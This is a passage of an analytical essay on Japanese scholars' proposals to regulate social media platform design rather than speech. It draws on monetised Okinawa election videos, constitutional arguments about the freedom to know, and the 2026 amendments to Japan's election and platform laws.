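In *沖縄知事選、県外からの動画配信が97％か* (*Were 97% of Okinawa Election Videos from Outside?*), the *Kobe Shimbun* (2026) traced three of the 100 most popular election videos to people in Okinawa and 59 to people outside the prefecture. The origin of the other 38 was unknown, but the newspaper thought they probably came from outside too.

The earnings matter most for Yamamoto's argument. Of the 50 accounts with the most views, 11 had also posted about the Hyogo race two years earlier. In a companion article, the newspaper estimated earnings for 330 videos, 98 of which came from these 11 accounts. The 11 accounts earned up to about 8.27 million yen, or 60 percent of the estimated total, which averages up to about 750,000 yen per account for one campaign.

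The newspaper used view counts rather than the accounts' actual income, and some of these people may be motivated by strong political views as well as money. Still, it seems from the figures that covering other people's elections can be a business, as we would expect from Yamamoto's account of payment.

### Why views are not votes

The Okinawa videos received about 260 views for every vote cast for the two main candidates. Unless voters spent most of the campaign watching them, many of the viewers must have lived elsewhere and had no vote. The count also includes repeat views, views that ended after a minute, and views by people who disagreed with the whole video. One 18-year-old told Furuta that she found the videos in her feed suspicious and skipped most of them, then decided by looking at the candidates' Instagram accounts.

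Popular opinion may also have shaped the videos. Furuta suspects that when opinion tilts slightly towards one side, creators who want views rush to join that side and the algorithm amplifies the tilt. If so, Koja's lead helped to produce the videos that favoured him, even if those videos later won him more support. Tamaki received about 39 percent of the votes cast for the two men, although none of the top 100 videos favoured him.

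Koja's win also has ordinary political explanations. Liu (2026), in the opinion column *自民黨等保守陣營苦等12年光復沖繩* (*Conservatives Retake Okinawa After a 12-Year Wait*), attributed it to the backing of six parties, a wish for change and voters who cared more about the economy than about American military bases.

After the 2025 upper house election, Tanihara told a Keio University discussion that his surveys had found a clear divide at around age 50. Younger people got their information mainly from YouTube and X and supported two smaller parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito. Older people relied on television and newspapers and favoured established parties. This link between media and voting may be misleading, because younger voters might have preferred the smaller parties anyway, perhaps over wages or taxes. Turnout rose by about six points, which Tanihara considered basically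 a good thing. He thought YouTube had brought in younger people.

To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to follow the same people through a campaign, record what they watched and compare them with similar people who saw something else. Such studies are becoming harder to do. Furuta (2026), in *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が効果を確かめるのか* (*Will Social Media Rules Work, and Who Will Check?*), noted that in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track posts. X now charges heavily for its data, and TikTok doesn't offer its research tools in Japan.

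## Why regulate platform design instead of speech?

Yamamoto favours regulating platform design through rules on ranking, transparency, data use and payment that don't determine which opinions or claims are lawful. Removing false posts one at a time, which he compares to Whac-A-Mole, requires someone to judge what is true. In September 2026 Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the communications minister, told *Toyo Keizai Online* that the government could not step in and declare something misinformation.

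### The constitutional argument

Yamamoto relies mainly on the 1989 Lepeta judgment, a case about taking notes in court, in which the Supreme Court derived the freedom to know from Article 21. Toriumi and Yamamoto emphasize the court's reference to "various" opinions. They accept that people may have a right to a narrow diet of information under Article 13, which protects the pursuit of happiness, but they read Lepeta to mean that the freedom to know protects access to variety. A football fan may therefore ignore politics, but she has a complaint if software hides it from her without her choosing that.

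Some newspaper reporters tell Yamamoto that the state should do nothing. In his lectures with Wakabayashi, he answered that it already helps them a good deal. Competition law lets publishers fix the retail price of newspapers and books, and the post office carries periodicals cheaply. In his view, varied information reached the public partly because the state had arranged for it.

Yamamoto's second argument concerns the freedom of cognitive process. Lawyers interested in neuroscience first proposed this freedom to protect the brain from unwanted scans and electromagnetic stimulation. Toriumi and Yamamoto extend it to the surroundings in which people think, including their feeds. It is hard to decide which influences violate this freedom, because people influence one another all the time, as when a candidate plays stirring music at a rally.

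In his slides for the ministry's study group, Yamamoto tentatively drew the line at deliberate intervention that actively uses psychology or neuroscience. That would cover a service that detects when a user is lonely and times its notifications to match. It might also cover much ordinary advertising. He found some support in the European Union's draft AI Act, which banned subliminal manipulation and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

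Yamamoto is more hesitant about Article 25, which guarantees everyone "minimum standards of wholesome and cultured living". He asks whether this requires the state to ensure that people can live thoughtfully, using System 2, in a healthy information environment. He is right to put this as a question, because Article 25 is the basis of Japan's welfare system and a court would struggle to decide how much calm thinking the state must make possible.

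### Platforms as a rival power

Yamamoto doubts that governments can manage platforms as they manage other companies. If they could, these arguments would need no special theory. In 2021 Australia debated a law to make platforms share revenue with news publishers. Google suggested that it might leave the country, Facebook temporarily stopped showing news there, and the government changed the bill.

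Yamamoto compares this power to the medieval Catholic Church's. A platform can suspend an account, as the church could excommunicate a believer, and people call Apple's commission on app sales the "Apple tax". Most users can't read the algorithms that govern them, just as most medieval Christians couldn't read a Latin Bible. He admits the comparison is very rough, but takes from it three models for how states and platforms might coexist.

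In the concordat model, the state and the platforms negotiate as equals, as kings once did with popes. Yamamoto's modern example is the Biden administration's 2023 agreement with technology companies on voluntary AI rules. In the fusion model, the state absorbs the platforms, as the Eastern Roman emperor controlled the church and as China controls its internet companies. Yamamoto thinks this can make government efficient but also increase surveillance and weaken minority rights. The separation model follows France, which drove the church out of public power. The EU is attempting something similar by claiming sovereignty over digital space.

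Yamamoto starts from the concordat because such agreements already exist, though he says he may end up preferring separation. He hesitates because he doesn't assume that governments deserve more trust than companies.

The "Constitution for Technology" in his 2026 abstract sounds closer to separation. It is meant to let democracies monitor and regulate the "pastoral power" of large technology companies, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for power that guides people as a shepherd guides a flock. The abstract doesn't name any institutions. Yamamoto pairs this constitution with "Autonomous Individual 2.0", a legal picture of people as both self-governing and vulnerable. In his lectures, he illustrates the idea with Odysseus, who knew he couldn't resist the Sirens' song and had himself tied to the mast in advance.

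Kento Yamamoto (2026), another constitutional scholar, helps to show what such a constitution might involve. *情報空間への国家介入の見取り図* (*A Map of State Intervention in the Information Space*) discusses "digital constitutionalism", the attempt to bring rights and democracy into spaces that private companies run. Courts could apply the constitution to companies directly, or the country could amend it. Parliament could also put constitutional values into ordinary laws, and governments could judge companies' own rules by those values. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's practical proposals need only ordinary laws and supervised self-regulation.

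### What Yamamoto would change

Transparency is the only measure that Yamamoto clearly wants the law to require. Competition among platforms lets users leave one that treats them badly, but only if they can see what each one does.

For other measures, Yamamoto looks to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to state the main factors behind their recommendations. Services that reach at least 10 percent of the EU's 450 million people must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. He likes letting platforms choose many of their own measures and having outsiders check the results. He also suggests co-regulation, in which companies regulate themselves with encouragement from the government.

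A feed without profiling would give people a real choice, but it might not change their politics. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from X's algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept their political views.

Toriumi and Yamamoto would limit that choice during elections. In their "elections mode", platforms would have to make room for candidates' policies, favour credible news, restrict resharing and limit microtargeted political adverts. They draw on a 1981 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Masami Ito, in a case about Japan's ban on door-to-door canvassing. Ito described a campaign as a contest under rules that ensure fairness, not one with as few restraints as possible. Outside elections, Yamamoto also wants reliable information to have "prominence", so that people can easily find basic news on platforms and internet-connected televisions.

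Yamamoto suggests that advertisers pay for content according to scores for safety and reliability instead of page views and viewing time. They would also check what their adverts appear beside. He hopes this would free the people who make adverts from chasing attention themselves.

Informational health also requires effort from users. Yamamoto's model is Japan's food education, which he credits with making people feel guilty about eating cup noodles every day. Toriumi and Yamamoto propose labels that show what kinds of content a service supplies, like nutrition labels on food. They also propose voluntary "information checkups" that tell users how varied and credible their sources are. Yamamoto would add "prebunking", in which people learn the tricks behind false stories before they encounter them. He suspects that a feed with a little bad content is healthier than one with none, so he doesn't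 want to remove it all.

Toriumi and Yamamoto insist that the government must neither define informational health nor impose it, and they warn of "information health fascism". They accept "lateral" help from the state, such as teaching, supporting a varied press and making sure platforms explain themselves. In 2022 they thought the law should intervene only in exceptional cases, and that strict rules for all platforms might lead to censorship. Yamamoto's 2024 call for compulsory transparency was therefore a modest step towards firmer regulation.

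### Can the state act in the name of free expression?

Lepeta was about a restriction that judges had imposed. Telling the state to redesign a company's feed goes much further than telling it to stop blocking information.

Kento Yamamoto finds one reply in the work of Masahiro Sogabe, another constitutional scholar. Sogabe argues that Article 21 also sets the state a goal, so the state must act if the information democracy needs runs short. He relies on a 2017 judgment on the NHK licence fee, in which the Supreme Court said that broadcasting should reach the public widely because it serves the right to know. However, reordering a feed makes some speakers less visible, which funding an additional broadcaster does not do.

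Kento Yamamoto's reply, which he offers tentatively, depends on why free expression matters. If it matters as a means of finding the truth or governing ourselves, keeping the state out makes sense only where it serves those ends. It may have served them in the age of print, when professionals did most of the publishing and readers had time to check what they read. If people have a right to speak simply because they are autonomous, results matter less. His argument makes the case for regulation depend on evidence that leaving platforms alone is failing, and that evidence is still weak when it comes to the loss of shared facts.

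Yamamoto also considers whether the old arguments for regulating television apply to platforms. One argument was that airwaves were scarce. Anyone can start a website, though people tend to gather on a few large services. Another was that lawmakers thought television was unusually influential, but nobody proved this scientifically, and he sees the same lack of proof for social media.

Another argument for regulation works better for platforms than it did for television. Nobuyoshi Ashibe, a leading constitutional scholar, feared that stations chasing ratings would all show the same kinds of popular programmes. Critics answered that stations didn't know exactly what viewers wanted, so they would vary their programmes to spread the risk. Platforms know much more about each user, so offering variety is riskier for them. Kento Yamamoto therefore suggests that the default feed should contain a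 balanced mix of content, much as the Broadcasting Act requires of stations. Users who preferred the attention-seeking version could switch to it.

Platforms can answer that ranking is their own speech. Toriumi and Yamamoto accept that platforms have freedom of expression, and Japan's Supreme Court said in 2017 that supplying search results is partly the search company's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices under its own content standards as expression. It did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, the kind that worries Yamamoto most.

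Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, said at a 2021 Keio symposium that democratic society would become extremely vulnerable if governments couldn't intervene in such "manipulative engines". The university's Global Research Institute reported his remarks in *"Democracy in Jeopardy" Brought About by Platforms* (2022). His warning is a good reason to want regulation, but it doesn't show that ranking isn't speech. Yamamoto may not need to show that, because broadcasters are speakers too and Japan regulates them. Still, making a company explain its ranking is easier to justify than making the company change it.

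### Who would set the balance?

An information law researcher at the roundtable after Yamamoto's 2024 lectures found the comparison with food attractive but saw a flaw in it. Scientists can roughly agree on what a balanced diet is, but people may never agree on a balanced diet of political ideas.

This is a serious problem for informational health, since Toriumi and Yamamoto leave its definition to future research. They rule out the government as judge and warn that even expert advisers could influence what people think. These safeguards limit the harm a bad definition could do, but they don't provide a good one. Kento Yamamoto suggests that platforms could set and publish their own categories and proportions, overseen by an outside body, as broadcasters do. The companies would still decide, but users could see and criticise their decisions.

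Prominence rules involve judging content more directly, because someone has to decide which sources are reliable. Kento Yamamoto concedes that rules about what to show first are rules about content. He finds them less alarming than bans, since people can still publish, but warns that a government could use the categories to push down views it dislikes. Toriumi and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto would leave the assessment to neutral organisations with published standards. Lessig expected people to disagree about whether such organisations were credible. Voters who already distrust the press, as many seem to have done in Hyogo, might also see a prominent newspaper article as proof of favouritism.

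Rules on disclosure and profiling largely avoid this problem because regulators can apply them without judging individual posts. Competition law can also avoid it. Kinoshita (2021), in *デジタル・メディア・プラットフォームの憲法理論* (*A Constitutional Theory of Digital Media Platforms*), argues that concentrated economic power itself threatens democracy. He proposes stricter antitrust enforcement, separating platforms from other commerce, and laws to keep platforms neutral and share their advertising revenue fairly.

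### Japan's 2026 election law

Japan's parliament took up some of these questions in July 2026, when it amended the Public Offices Election Act and the Information Distribution Platform Act. A lower house committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper. From 1 March 2027, large platforms must take measures against false, distorted or unlawful information that could make elections unfair.

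The law applies to 13 companies. The ministry designated nine in 2025, including Google, Meta, TikTok and X. It added four on 31 August 2026, including the operators of the art site pixiv and the blogging service note, as INTERNET Watch (2026) reported in *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加* (*Ministry Adds pixiv, note and Others to Its List of Large Platforms*).

The ministry published draft guidelines on 23 October and took comments until 24 November. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* (*Draft Guidelines Recommend Election Disinformation Measures to Large Platforms*; Akinai, 2026) describes the draft's suggested measures in nine areas, including hiring legal experts, detecting automated posts and warning users about AI-generated images. Each company chooses what to do.

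| Subject | Yamamoto's proposals | The 2026 law and draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Reward quality as well as attention | Review payments tied to views; stop payments where posts could harm an election |
| Ranking | Prominence for reliable news; a feed without profiling | Prominence for official and candidate information; lower ranking for false information |
| Deletion | Only after milder measures fail | No duty to delete; a warning against needless deletion |
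| Disclosure | How the ranking works | A yearly report on measures and their results |
| Period | All year, with special rules for elections | Elections |

The guidelines most closely resemble Yamamoto's ideas where they ask companies to reduce the financial incentive to spread harmful posts. Changing the general terms on which a platform pays for views would affect true and false posts alike. Stopping payment for particular posts requires someone to judge them first, although the author could still publish.

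The bill's sponsors left open whether the law would cover payment. *Akahata* reported that Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, asked whether the required measures included limits on payment. One sponsor replied that the parties would discuss what to put in the guidelines. Yamazoe argued that such limits wouldn't restrict campaigning itself. He also blamed Japan's strict campaign rules and called for more public debates in which candidates could answer false claims, a remedy that relies on more speech, in line with the marketplace of ideas.

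The resemblance doesn't show that Yamamoto influenced the law. He chaired a ministry working group that published an interim report on illegal and harmful information in September 2025, but the bill came from a cross-party council of legislators.

The penalties also fit his view that the law should compel transparency. A company faces no penalty for choosing weak measures, but if it fails to publish its yearly report, the minister can recommend and then order a correction. Disobeying the order carries a fine of up to 100 million yen for the company, and up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen for the individuals responsible.

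However, the report covers what a company did about elections, not how its feed normally works. The company also assesses its own results, though the draft asks it to be as critical and objective as possible. Furuta finds the guidelines reasonable but points out that outsiders won't be able to check whether the measures worked. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get platforms' data, but Japan has no equivalent.
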